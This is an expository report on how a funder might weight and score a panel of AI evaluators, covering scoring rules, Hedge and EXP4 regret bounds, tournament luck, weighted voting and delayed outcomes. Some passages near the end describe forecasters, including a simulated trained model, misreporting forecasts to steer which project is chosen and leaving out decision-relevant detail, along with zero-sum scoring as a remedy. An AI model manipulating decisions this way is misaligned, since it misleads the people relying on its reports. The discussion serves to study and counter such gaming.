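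Squared error suits a funder that does not know its threshold. Suppose refusal is worth c, and average the funder's payoff over all values of c between 0 and 1. For a forecast p and an outcome θ of 0 or 1, the average payoff is

(1 + θ)/2 − (p − θ)²/2.

The first term is the welfare from a perfect forecast, so half the squared error is the welfare lost by using the actual forecast, averaged over thresholds. For F and G, the difference of 0.04 in squared error is a difference of 0.02 in average welfare. G's advantage is zero for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 but approaches 0.1 just outside that range.

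Other scoring rules give more importance to other thresholds. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that a small error e in a forecast raises expected squared error by e² whatever the true probability p is, but lowers the expected log score by about e²/(2p(1 − p)). The same small error therefore lowers the expected log score about 25 times as much when the true probability is 1% as when it is 50%. The log score thus suits a funder whose decisions depend on whether the risk of a disaster is 1% or 2%.

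If the funder makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, the welfare-based penalty is the right measure. But if an evaluator will advise many users with different thresholds, its general accuracy is a better guide to its usefulness.

### When the options depend on the evaluator

Ning also tested what happens when sellers adapt to an AI buyer. In an artificial market for subscriptions, two sellers each chose one of three markups and one of three ways to describe the same fees, some of which made prices harder to compare. Ning tested the language model Qwen3-8B on all 81 combinations in 48 scenarios. In the "calculator" version, the model wrote an arithmetic expression for each contract's total price, and a program calculated the totals and picked the better offer. In the "disclosure" version, the model received the correct totals and compared the offers itself.

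With equal weight on all 81 combinations, the calculator version chose an optimal offer in 84.00% of decisions, compared with 68.57% for disclosure. Its average loss was also lower, at 8.22 units versus 13.23.

Ning then computed strategies from which neither seller could profit by deviating, and chose the ones worst for the buyer. Under these strategies, the buyer's surplus was 53.06 with disclosure and 32.92 with the calculator. Both sellers charged a markup of 4 with the calculator and none with disclosure, possibly because the calculator's remaining errors were ones they could profit from.

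This reversal may not be robust. When Ning took the seller strategies from 32 scenarios and applied them to the other 16, disclosure led by 25.51 units, with a 95% interval from 10.69 to 42.08. But recomputing the strategies on resampled scenarios gave a range from −13.32 to 33.77, which includes zero. The experiment also used only one small model and no real sellers.

If the reversal is real, Hedge could miss it. The buyer's average surplus in the 16 test scenarios depended on which version the sellers had adapted to:

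| Sellers adapted to | Surplus with calculator | Surplus with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 26.51 | 21.03 |
| Disclosure | 49.83 | 52.02 |

A buyer that starts with the calculator will get the offers in the first row. The calculator does better on those offers, so its weight grows, even though the buyer could earn about twice as much by switching to disclosure and waiting for the sellers to adapt. Regret compares the group with its best member on the options that arose, not on those that would have arisen if the buyer had followed a different member. The same could happen to a funder if applicants write their proposals to suit the evaluator with the most weight.

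### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the funder accepts welfare as its measure and wants to know whether the leading evaluator is really the best. Assume that outcomes are independent and that the best evaluator's expected penalty is lower than every rival's by at least Δ.

Take one rival and subtract the best evaluator's penalty from the rival's on each grant. This difference lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is at least Δ. The rival can draw level after n grants only if the average difference is at least Δ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Here the range is 2, so the probability is at most

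exp(−2nΔ²/2²) = exp(−nΔ²/2).

With N − 1 rivals, the probability that at least one of them draws level is at most (N − 1)·exp(−nΔ²/2). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (2/Δ²)·ln((N − 1)/δ).

For ten evaluators and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,039 outcomes if the gap is 0.1 and about 26,000 if the gap is 0.02. The number of evaluators matters much less. With 100 evaluators and a gap of 0.1, about 1,518 outcomes would suffice.

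*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves almost the same formula for forecasters scored by squared error, with N in place of N − 1. It also shows that any method needs on the order of this many outcomes in the worst case.

Many cases require fewer outcomes than the worst case. If two evaluators give the same advice on 80% of grants, their penalties can differ only on the other 20%, so luck has less effect on the gap between them. Suppose the verdicts are yes-or-no, the gap is 0.1 and each of nine rivals disagrees with the best evaluator on 20% of grants. A normal approximation then gives about 120 outcomes instead of 1,039. The funder should therefore compare evaluators grant by grant, because separate error bars around their averages ignore how often they agree. The funder will need more outcomes if they depend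 on each other, since a hundred grants that all depend on the approval of one drug provide little more evidence than a single grant.

Low regret is much easier to achieve than a reliable ranking. If two evaluators differ by 0.001 per grant, the formula gives about six million outcomes as the number needed to tell them apart with 95% confidence. But following the wrong one for 1,000 grants loses only one unit of welfare in expectation. The regret bound holds even without a gap between evaluators, so with ten evaluators the funder can stay within 34 units of the best over 1,000 grants without learning which one is best.

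The weights can also strongly favor one evaluator when all of them are equally good. Suppose each of ten evaluators has a 10% chance of erring on each of 1,000 grants, independently of the others. At η = 0.136, luck alone will typically leave the leader with around 40% of the total weight instead of 10%.

### Luck in forecasting competitions

The same problem arises in forecasting competitions, where the gaps are usually smaller. If every event has a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has an expected squared error only 0.01 higher than one who knows the true probability. Luck moves the worse forecaster's score by about 0.1 on a single question, and its average score over 100 questions by about 0.01. MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. About 270 questions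 would be enough for 95% confidence. The Hoeffding formula gives 60,000 because it allows for differences of up to 1 on each question, while the scores here never differ by more than 0.11.

MacKay won a University of York tournament for forecasting the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, by a margin of 0.002 in average score. Being fairly sure that the winner was the best forecaster would have required a margin of about 0.02, so MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck.

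Luck matters even more when there are many contestants. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. One-on-one, a contestant with a typical error of 5 points beat one with an error of 10 points 77% of the time. Yet the tournament winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best contestants made nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. A few of the many less accurate contestants scored higher because their errors happened to be in the direction of the actual outcomes.

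This effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. It also depends on the assumption that contestants err independently, which Aldous considers unrealistic for people who judge the same evidence. In a panel of ten AI evaluators with similar errors, a weak member is less likely to come first by luck, but comparing hundreds of prompts on 100 test cases is much like the simulated tournament.

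Some competitions choose winners partly at random, which reduces the incentive to report strategically but requires more events to identify the best forecaster. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the ELF mechanism, which awards one point per event by lottery and picks the forecaster with the most points as the winner. A forecaster's chance of getting each point is 1/N, plus 1/N times the difference between its own score and the average score of the others, where N is the number of forecasters. A perfect forecaster whose rivals are always wrong gets each point with a probability of only 2/N, while each rival's chance is slightly below 1/N. With many such rivals, one of them may well end up with more points by luck.

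Frongillo and colleagues reduced the number of events known to suffice for ELF from the order of N²·ln N to N·ln N, and showed that it cannot grow more slowly with N. They also analysed a rule that draws the winner at random according to multiplicative weights shares. The table shows the numbers that their formulas give for a gap of 0.1 and a 5% risk of choosing someone worse than that:

| Way of choosing the winner | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
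|---|---|---|
| Best total score, honest reports | 1,060 | 1,520 |
| ELF, earlier bound | 107,000 | 17.6 million |
| ELF, later bound | 30,000 | 444,000 |
| Draw by multiplicative weights shares | 120,000 | 166,000 |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the true requirements may be much lower. Still, a gap of 0.1 is large for squared error, since it separates a perfect forecaster from one that is off by 32 percentage points on every question. A funder that has no reason to expect strategic reports should compare total penalties, since a lottery only adds noise.

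*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is meant to reduce the noise instead. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster that said 6% gets a terrible score. WOMAC scores each forecaster against an average of the best other forecasters' predictions, which might be 4% here. It chooses those forecasters by how well they predicted the actual outcomes of the other questions.

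Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two human forecasting competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored the forecasters on 5 to 40 of the questions and compared these scores with the forecasters' squared errors on ten others. In both competitions, WOMAC scores predicted those errors better than ordinary scores did. However, the theory behind WOMAC assumes that forecasters are independent given the truth. If the best AI evaluators share a blind spot, WOMAC would penalise an evaluator that doesn't have it.

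### Log-odds weights

Hedge weights are also not the best weights for counting votes. Suppose evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and evaluator i is right with a known probability pᵢ, independently of the others and whichever answer is true. By Bayes' rule, its verdict multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the group is right most often if each vote has the weight

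vᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) attributes this rule to Nitzan and Paroush. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their weights are 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2. The best expert outweighs the other four combined, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under a simple majority.

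Log-odds weights help most when judges differ in accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that a simple majority vote is optimal for equally accurate language models. In simulations with six independent judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that learned weights helped meaningfully when the judges differed in quality, but little when all were strong. For judges only slightly better than chance, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that the advantage of log-odds weights, measured by a bound on the group's error, grows with the variance of the judges' accuracies.

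Hedge can do much worse than these weights because it is designed only to match the best single evaluator. Suppose one evaluator is right 75% of the time and four others 70%, all independently. The log-odds weights are 1.10 for the first and 0.85 for each of the others, so the group follows the simple majority and is right 85% of the time. After 1,000 grants, Hedge would typically have about 99% of its weight on the best evaluator, and the group would be right about 75% of the time.

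If the four weaker evaluators are copies of one model, the result reverses. They always vote together, and their combined log-odds weight of 3.39 means their vote always decides the group's answer, so the group is right only 70% of the time. Hedge would still approach 75%, since its guarantee does not require independence.

AI judges' errors are often far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied a panel of ten judges and found an average error correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Among highly accurate frontier models, the correlation was 0.56, and these judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* weighted votes by each judge's accuracy, estimated from known answers. This raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on one dataset and left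 it unchanged on three others.

The funder must also estimate the accuracies, but rough estimates may be enough. In the example with five experts, Abramowitz and colleagues find that the group would still be right 89.8% of the time if the funder believed the experts were right only 52%, 52%, 52%, 54% and 58% of the time.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the funder can estimate each evaluator's accuracy from the record that Hedge already keeps. An evaluator with a total penalty of L after n verdicts has an estimated accuracy of 1 − L/n, which gives a log-odds weight of ln((n − L)/L). The funder can use these weights to count votes, provided it first checks how often the evaluators are wrong on the same cases.

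### Bayesian updating

The shares are Bayesian probabilities if the penalty is log loss (the negative of the log score) and η = 1. Each update then multiplies an evaluator's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

These shares measure accuracy even when accuracy makes no difference to the decisions. In the example of F and G, each project multiplies the odds in favour of G by about 1.10 on average, so G would typically lead by 20 to 1 after about 33 projects. With the welfare-based penalty and a threshold of one half, the two evaluators would still be level after 33,000 projects.

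But Bayesian shares can be very misleading if none of the evaluators is right. Suppose the true success rates in the two halves are 30% and 70%. F's forecasts of 40% and 60% are then slightly better by log loss than G's 20% and 80%, though both are wrong. After 1,000 projects, there is about an 85% chance that either F or G holds more than 95% of the total weight, including about a 25% chance that G does. A learning rate below 1 would make such false certainty less common, but the shares would no longer be posterior probabilities.

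## When only the chosen option's outcome is seen

A funder rarely learns the welfare of every option. If the vaccine wins the grant, nobody builds the battery or plants the seed, so the welfare of those two options stays unknown. Most decisions that AI evaluators inform are like this. A hospital sees how a patient does only on the treatment it gave, and a company sees how customers respond only to the product it launched. This kind of information is called bandit feedback, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees the payout only from the machine they played.

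Hedge therefore needs a substitute for the welfare-based penalty that uses only the welfare of the chosen option.

### Charging only the backers

The obvious substitute is to charge each evaluator for the outcome in proportion to its support for the chosen project a:

qᵢ(a)·(1 − W(a)).

In the earlier example, B put 0.8 of its support on the vaccine, while A favoured the battery and C the seed. If the funder chooses the vaccine, which has a welfare of 0.9, B receives a penalty of 0.08 and A and C receive 0.02 each, so B is penalized the most even though it gave the best advice.

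Bad luck that affects every project also no longer cancels out. With full feedback, a recession that lowered the welfare of all three projects by 0.1 raised every penalty equally and left the shares unchanged. Under this rule, the same recession raises B's penalty by 0.08 and the others' by only 0.02.

An evaluator that always recommends refusal scores best, because a refused project has no outcome to penalize. Suppose one evaluator backs 300 projects and a second rejects them all. The funder funds all 300, and 270 succeed. The first evaluator has a total penalty of 30 and the second has none, so at η = 0.136 the second ends up with 98% of their combined weight. The funder would then stop funding almost anything, even though 90% of the projects succeeded.

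Rewarding evaluators for welfare, instead of penalizing them for the shortfall, only reverses the bias. An evaluator that backs every project then gains weight from each one that does any good. Judging each evaluator only on the cases where the funder followed its advice would make a low-weight evaluator's record mostly reflect the others' judgement, because the funder follows its advice mainly when they agree with it.

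### EXP4

The backers-only rule is biased because an option's shortfall counts only when the funder picks that option. Evaluators are therefore charged almost nothing for bad advice that the funder rarely follows. If the funder chooses at random with known probabilities, it can correct for this by dividing each charge by the probability of choosing that option. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues built this correction into EXP4, an algorithm named for the words "exponential", "exploration", "exploitation" and "expert", in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simplified version, which works as follows in this report's notation.

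1. Compute the shares pᵢ and the blended support Q(a) = Σ pᵢ·qᵢ(a) of every option.
2. Choose one option at random, with probabilities Q(a).
3. Observe its welfare and charge each evaluator cᵢ = qᵢ(a)·(1 − W(a))/Q(a).
4. Update every weight: w ← w·exp(−η·cᵢ).

The charge is an unbiased estimate of the penalty that the evaluator would have received with full feedback. Since the draw picks option a with probability Q(a), the expected charge is

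Σ Q(a)·qᵢ(a)·(1 − W(a))/Q(a) = Σ qᵢ(a)·(1 − W(a)) = 1 − Σ qᵢ(a)·W(a) = ℓᵢ.

The probabilities cancel, and the second step holds because each evaluator's support adds up to 1. The funder never divides by zero, because it can only draw options with some blended support. The proof assumes nothing about how welfare arises, only that the funder draws with the probabilities it records.

With equal weights, the three evaluators would pay the following amounts:

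| Project drawn | Probability | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.27 | 2.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Vaccine | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Seed | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Average over the draw | | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The average penalties equal those under full feedback. B still receives the largest penalty if the draw picks the vaccine, but A and C risk much larger penalties if it picks their own favourites. The recession would likewise add exactly 0.1 to each average, although its effect in any one round would still be uneven.

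To deal with the evaluator that rejects every proposal, the funder has to treat refusal as an option with its own welfare. If refusing a proposal frees money worth 0.3, that evaluator's average loss is 0.7 per proposal.

### The cost of seeing one outcome

The estimates are right on average but can be very noisy. An option's estimated loss is (1 − W(a))/Q(a) if the funder draws it and zero otherwise, so its variance is (1 − W(a))²·(1/Q(a) − 1). For a project with a welfare of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 if the funder draws it half the time, but about 5 if the funder draws it 1% of the time. When the funder does draw a project that had a 1% chance, an evaluator that fully backed it gets an estimated loss of 50. Even at the low learning rate that suits EXP4 here, about 0.039, this one loss would cut the evaluator's weight by 86%.

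The regret bound survives because large charges are rare. Its proof again tracks the sum of the weights, and gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2)·S,

where S is the expected sum, over all rounds, of the share-weighted average of the squared charges. Option a's estimated loss has an expected square of at most 1/Q(a), but the evaluators that back it hold only enough weight to give it blended support Q(a). The two factors cancel, so each option adds at most 1 to S per round. With K options and T rounds, S is at most K·T, and the best learning rate gives

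regret ≤ √(2·K·T·ln N).

For three projects, ten evaluators and 1,000 grants, the bound is about 118, compared with 34 under full feedback. Seeing only one of three outcomes accounts for a factor of √3. The remaining factor of 2 arises because Hoeffding's lemma doesn't apply in the proof, as the charges have no fixed upper limit. The funder would need 12,000 grants instead of 1,000 to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.034 per grant.

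Unlike the bound for Hedge, this one grows with the number of options, K. No algorithm can avoid this entirely, because regret in the worst case is at least of order √(K·T·ln(N/K)), according to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A funder with few evaluators and many proposals has a tighter bound, because the proof allows K to be replaced by the sum over all options of the largest support that any evaluator gives them. This sum never exceeds the number of evaluators, so with ten evaluators and 500 competing proposals, the bound is 215 rather than 1,517.

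These bounds limit expected regret, but a single run can do worse. Two common modifications make very large charges less likely. The version in *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives every option a minimum probability of γ/K. With γ = 0.05 and three projects, no charge can exceed 60, but the extra random choices could reduce welfare by up to 50 units over 1,000 grants. *Explore no more* (2015) instead adds a small constant to the probability in the denominator, which makes the charges slightly too low but much steadier. The resulting algorithm, EXP4-IX, has a regret bound that holds with high probability, with a leading constant only twice the best known one for expected regret.

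Ranking the evaluators is harder than keeping regret low. EXP4 soon stops drawing options that only low-weight evaluators support, so it learns least about the evaluators whose weights it has already lowered. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts* (Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh, 2021) proposes a variant of the related algorithm Exp4.P that makes it possible to infer correct rankings while keeping the regret bound's order of growth the same.

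A funder that cared only about ranking the evaluators could draw all three projects with equal probability. The estimated difference between two evaluators would then lie between −3 and 3, instead of between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the funder would need nine times as many outcomes, or about 9,350 instead of 1,039 for ten evaluators and a gap of 0.1. It would also be ignoring the evaluators' advice the whole time.

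Part of the difficulty is that the funder must choose an option to see its outcome. An exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* considers a player who can observe one option per round without having to choose it, when outcomes come from a stable random process. Regret then stops growing with time, because the player can explore without taking a bad option. A software company can sometimes do this by running a rejected program in a test environment while using another.

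### When random choice is unacceptable

Drawing at random is reasonable when all the options are decent and the stakes of each choice are small. A funder would not give a project that might release a pathogen even a 1% chance of being drawn. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that people often cannot commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Errors in these probabilities bias the scores. If a committee overrules the draw so often that a project's real chance is 2% instead of the recorded 1%, the expected penalty for backing it doubles.

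The funder could veto unacceptable projects and draw among the rest, but it must then decide how to score support for a vetoed project. Suppose it vetoes the battery and charges nothing for supporting it. The average charges become 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.42 for C. A now looks best because it put most of its support on the battery, which will never be tested.

Rescaling each evaluator's remaining support to add up to 1 fixes this. The averages are then 0.23 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.42 for C. But the record now covers only the choice between the vaccine and the seed, and A would get the same score even if the battery had been the best project. If the funder is sure that a vetoed project is bad, it can penalize support for that project directly, but then it is grading the evaluators by its own opinion.

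### Comparing a decision-maker with an adviser

If the funder never chooses at random, even an unlimited record may not show who is better informed. Babichenko shows why by comparing a decision-maker with a rival adviser, such as a government and its opposition. One of them has all the other's information and more. An outside observer sees both picks but only the outcome of the decision-maker's pick.

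Suppose first that the decision-maker and the adviser each pick what they think best. Refusing a project is worth 2, while funding it is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so funding is better if the chance of success is above one half. In a third of cases, both prefer refusal. In another third, both prefer funding, and 80% of those projects succeed. In the remaining third, the decision-maker refuses projects that the adviser would have funded.

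This record fits two opposite explanations. The adviser may be better informed, and 80% of the disputed projects would have succeeded. Or the decision-maker may be better informed, and only 40% would have. Since nobody funds the disputed projects, more data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right.

A little randomness would. If the decision-maker funded a random 5% of the disputed projects, 1,000 proposals would yield about 17 such outcomes. This is enough to tell 80% from 40% with less than a 5% chance of error either way. (The same division by probability that EXP4 uses for choices also works for audits of a random sample of cases.)

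#### When both want to win

Babichenko's main results concern two parties who care only about winning the comparison. The observer gives each round a score and picks the winner by the average. Surprisingly, this can work even though honest choices reveal nothing. If the two parties choose simultaneously among n options, and welfare u is always positive, the following score identifies the better-informed one in the long run:

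- +u if the two picks match;
- −u/(n − 1) if they differ.

The decision-maker wins if the average is zero or higher, and otherwise the adviser wins. So the decision-maker tries to match the adviser's pick, and the adviser tries to avoid a match.

Suppose there are two options, worth 3 and 1, and both parties know which is which. The decision-maker's only safe strategy is to pick the better option a quarter of the time, which makes the expected score zero whatever the adviser does. In general, the decision-maker must pick each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected welfare, so the right strategy depends on knowing which option is best.

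Suppose only the adviser knows which option is worth 3. If the decision-maker picks each option half the time, the adviser can always recommend the worse one. Their picks then differ half the time, for a score of −3, and match half the time, for a score of +1, so the average is −1 and the adviser wins. If the decision-maker knows more than the adviser, it can ignore the extra information and play the strategy that is safe given what the adviser knows, which secures an average of at least zero.

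For a finite number of rounds T, Babichenko lowers the decision-maker's threshold for the total score from zero to −T^(3/4) to allow for bad luck. With 1,000 rounds, the threshold is about −178, so an adviser whose advantage is worth less than about 0.18 per round would usually lose despite being better informed.

The test identifies the better-informed party but leads to very bad decisions. With options worth 99 and 1, the decision-maker would pick the better one only 1% of the time. Other scores that identify the better-informed party can lead to better decisions. But with two options, none exceeds the limit mentioned earlier of half the achievable welfare, which a coin flip already reaches.

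One solution is to test rarely. If only rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on count for the comparison, there are infinitely many tests, but they make up a shrinking fraction of all rounds (31 of the first 1,000). In the other rounds, the decision-maker gets a small extra chance of being declared the winner, and this chance grows with the welfare achieved. This mechanism identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as desired, and average welfare approaches the optimum.

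#### When one party chooses first

Babichenko proves that no score of this kind works in general if one party sees the other's pick before choosing. An exception is the choice between a safe option of known value, such as refusing a project, and a risky one, such as funding it. If the adviser speaks first, the observer can ignore all refusals and score each funded project by how much worse the adviser's recommendation was than the alternative. A better-informed decision-maker can win by funding exactly the projects on which the adviser is wrong. Unfortunately, these include bad projects that the adviser recommended, which the decision-maker funds only to expose the mistake.

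If the decision-maker goes first, the exception no longer applies. An adviser may know that a refusal was a mistake but cannot prove it.

#### Which assumptions apply to AI evaluators

A funder using AI evaluators faces two of the conditions behind these negative results: the outcomes of rejected projects stay hidden, and nobody knows what record a well-informed evaluator should have. But the funder chooses the projects and is not usually one of the parties being tested, so it can draw projects at random and use EXP4. It can also keep the evaluators from seeing each other's answers.

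The assumption that one party knows everything the other knows is less realistic, because models from different developers may each be better on some kinds of project. EXP4 handles this because it only compares average penalties. Whether AI evaluators act to win depends on how developers train them. If a developer trains a model on the score, the results about strategic parties are a useful warning. For a fixed model that never receives the score, the example of the disputed projects is more relevant.

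Babichenko also shows that both objectives become achievable if the parties take turns as decision-maker and the observer then compares the welfare each achieved. Drawing one evaluator at random and scoring only that evaluator is similar, but wastes information. EXP4 instead uses each outcome to score every evaluator that supported the chosen project. For ten evaluators and 1,000 grants, the regret bound is 215 when only the drawn evaluator is scored, and 118 for EXP4 with three projects.

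### Scoring forecasts instead of choices

Evaluators can also forecast what will happen if the funder picks a given project. In Babichenko's model, asking both parties to forecast the welfare of the chosen option makes them easy to compare, because the better-informed one will have the lower average squared error. This method scores only forecasts that the funder can check.

However, if the forecasts also determine the choice, an evaluator may steer the funder towards a project that is easy to predict. Hudson recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to grants. Suppose a vaccine has a 50% chance of success and a seed has a 25% chance. The funder picks the project with the higher forecast and pays the evaluator by the log score. If the evaluator reports both chances honestly, the funder picks the vaccine and the evaluator's expected score is −0.69. If it is honest about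 the seed but claims that the vaccine has only a 20% chance, the funder picks the seed and the expected score rises to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is a single forecaster and the funder always picks the option that looks best.

#### Decision scoring rules

Chen and colleagues (2011), whose result Hudson also discusses, solved the problem by having the funder choose at random, with every option given some chance of being chosen. The chosen option's score is divided by the probability of choosing it. As in EXP4, the probabilities cancel, so the evaluator's expected payment is the sum of its expected scores for both projects, whichever one the funder favours. In the example, this sum is −1.26 for honest forecasts and −1.48 if the evaluator understates the vaccine's chances.

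Such decision scoring rules share EXP4's drawback that every option, including the dangerous ones, needs a positive probability. Making those probabilities tiny does not solve the problem, because training an AI system on such rare outcomes takes enormous amounts of data.

#### Joint scoring rules

Hudson avoids randomness by scoring at least two forecasters against each other. With two, each receives its own score for the chosen project minus the other's. Choosing a more predictable project raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the funder towards one. The funder takes the most favourable forecast for each project and picks the project that looks best on those forecasts.

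If both evaluators claim that the vaccine has a 20% chance, the funder picks the seed. But if one of them tells the truth instead, the funder picks the vaccine, and the honest evaluator expects to beat the other by 0.22. An evaluator that exaggerates a project's chances can likewise be beaten by a rival that forecasts that project honestly. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the funder picks the project it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and that the forecasts for this project are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

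Forecasts for the other projects are only weakly reliable, because an evaluator loses nothing by telling a modest lie about a project that isn't chosen. If the funder wants honest forecasts for several projects, it can choose at random among the acceptable projects while never choosing the dangerous ones.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training was designed to let a model raise its score by influencing which action was chosen. Under ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but accuracy over all actions eventually fell sharply and the decision-maker's utility stopped rising. Accuracy and utility both kept improving under zero-sum scoring. Zero-sum scoring between two different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and worked faster than training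 in which the forecasts could no longer affect the choice.

The theory assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Each then has an expected score of zero, so joint scoring helps the funder choose well but doesn't rank the evaluators. If one evaluator knows more than the others, it should tend to win on the projects the funder chooses, but Hudson leaves the theory for forecasters with different information to future work.

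A forecast can also mislead by leaving out detail, and the funder cannot discover this for an option it did not take, because it never sees that option's outcome. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. Major failures are worth 0 and minor ones 5, and the old system's failures are mostly minor while the new one's are mostly major. With full detail, the old system has the higher expected utility, 7.60 versus 7.45. If the forecast lumps all failures together and the company values them at 2.5, the new system appears better, 7.83 versus 7.10.

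Their remedy is to reward a second AI system for adding detail that changes the decision, and to take that reward from the first system. This gives the first system a reason to include whatever matters to the decision. Hudson and colleagues apply this to language models that select a small set of software tests, so that a weaker judge can decide which of two programs is better.

### Learning from the group's result alone

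Sometimes the funder does not know which outcome to attribute to which evaluator. For example, when several language models vote on the answer to a question, the user may learn only whether the group's answer was right. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, study how to learn voting weights for such a group. They criticise EXP4 because, like Hedge, it is designed only to match the best single evaluator.

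Their own method needs more than the group's result. It scores every model's answer in each round, which amounts to full feedback, and estimates each model's accuracy from these scores. It then searches for the weights that would make the group most accurate if each model were as good as the data plausibly allow. As a baseline, Liu and Etesami used the zooming algorithm, which treats each set of voting weights as a single option and observes only the result for the weights it tried. The table shows the group's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

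| Task | Number of models | Scores for every model | Group's result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 | 43.3% | 36.9% |
| GSM8K | 6 | 91.8% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K | 9 | 92.7% | 60.4% |
| BoolQ | 4 | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| BoolQ | 5 | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| BoolQ | 9 | 67.5% | 48.3% |

The difference was largest with nine models, which have many more possible sets of weights to try. Missing information may explain only part of the difference, because the zooming algorithm also makes no use of how votes combine. If a question has a known correct answer, the user can check every model's answer with little extra work and has no reason to rely on the group's result.

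Even with scores for every model, voting did not always beat the best single model, phi-4. In separate tests, phi-4 had answered 92.7% of the GSM8K problems correctly, the same as the nine-model vote. On BoolQ it had scored 71.6%, about four percentage points more than the nine models scored together while the method was still learning their weights.

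## When outcomes arrive late and evaluators change meanwhile

So far we have assumed that every outcome arrives before the next decision. Real grants take years to show results, and the funder has to decide on other proposals in the meantime. Suppose it makes 99 further decisions before it learns how a project turned out. Assume full feedback again, so that the delay is the only difficulty.

### Running copies of Hedge in turn

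The simplest solution is to run 100 copies of Hedge, each with its own weights, and use them in turn. Copy 1 handles proposals 1, 101, 201 and so on, and copy 2 handles proposals 2, 102, 202 and so on. By a copy's next turn, the outcome of its previous decision has arrived, so it can update its weights before deciding again. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) credits this construction to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002).

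A delay of d decisions requires d + 1 copies, and each copy makes T/(d + 1) of the decisions. Adding up their regret bounds gives

(d + 1)·√((T/(2(d + 1)))·ln N) = √(d + 1)·√((T/2)·ln N).

With ten evaluators and 1,000 grants, each copy makes ten decisions and has a regret of at most 3.39. The combined bound for all 100 copies is about 339, or 0.34 per grant, which is about a third of the welfare scale. Without delay, the bound would be about 34.

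No method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the evaluators' penalties stay the same within each block of 100 proposals and change unpredictably between blocks. The funder learns the first outcome of each block only after the block ends, so its 1,000 grants amount to ten decisions, each with stakes 100 times as high.

Delay does much less harm if outcomes come from a stable random process. Joulani and colleagues show that delay then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, because old outcomes still predict new ones. At a fixed learning rate, the funder learns everything 99 grants later. If the ten evaluators' average penalty is 0.1 higher than the best evaluator's, this delay reduces welfare by at most about 10 units.

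Separate copies are also a poor way to keep a track record, because the funder would have 100 sets of weights, each based on at most ten outcomes. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019) object in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* that each copy uses only part of the data and learns nothing from the others. The funder also has to know the longest delay beforehand to set the number of copies, as *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020) points out. BOLD, an algorithm by Joulani and colleagues, avoids this requirement by creating a new copy only when all existing ones are waiting for an outcome.

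### Keeping one set of weights

Korotin and colleagues analyse a simpler rule, Delayed Hedge, which keeps a single set of weights and applies each penalty whenever it arrives. Its regret is at most

(ln N)/η + η·T/8 + η·D/4,

where D is the total delay. To calculate D, the funder counts for each grant how many further decisions it made before the outcome arrived, and adds up these counts. The last term appears because each missing outcome can change the group's expected penalty by at most η/4. With the best learning rate, the bound is √((T/2 + D)·ln N).

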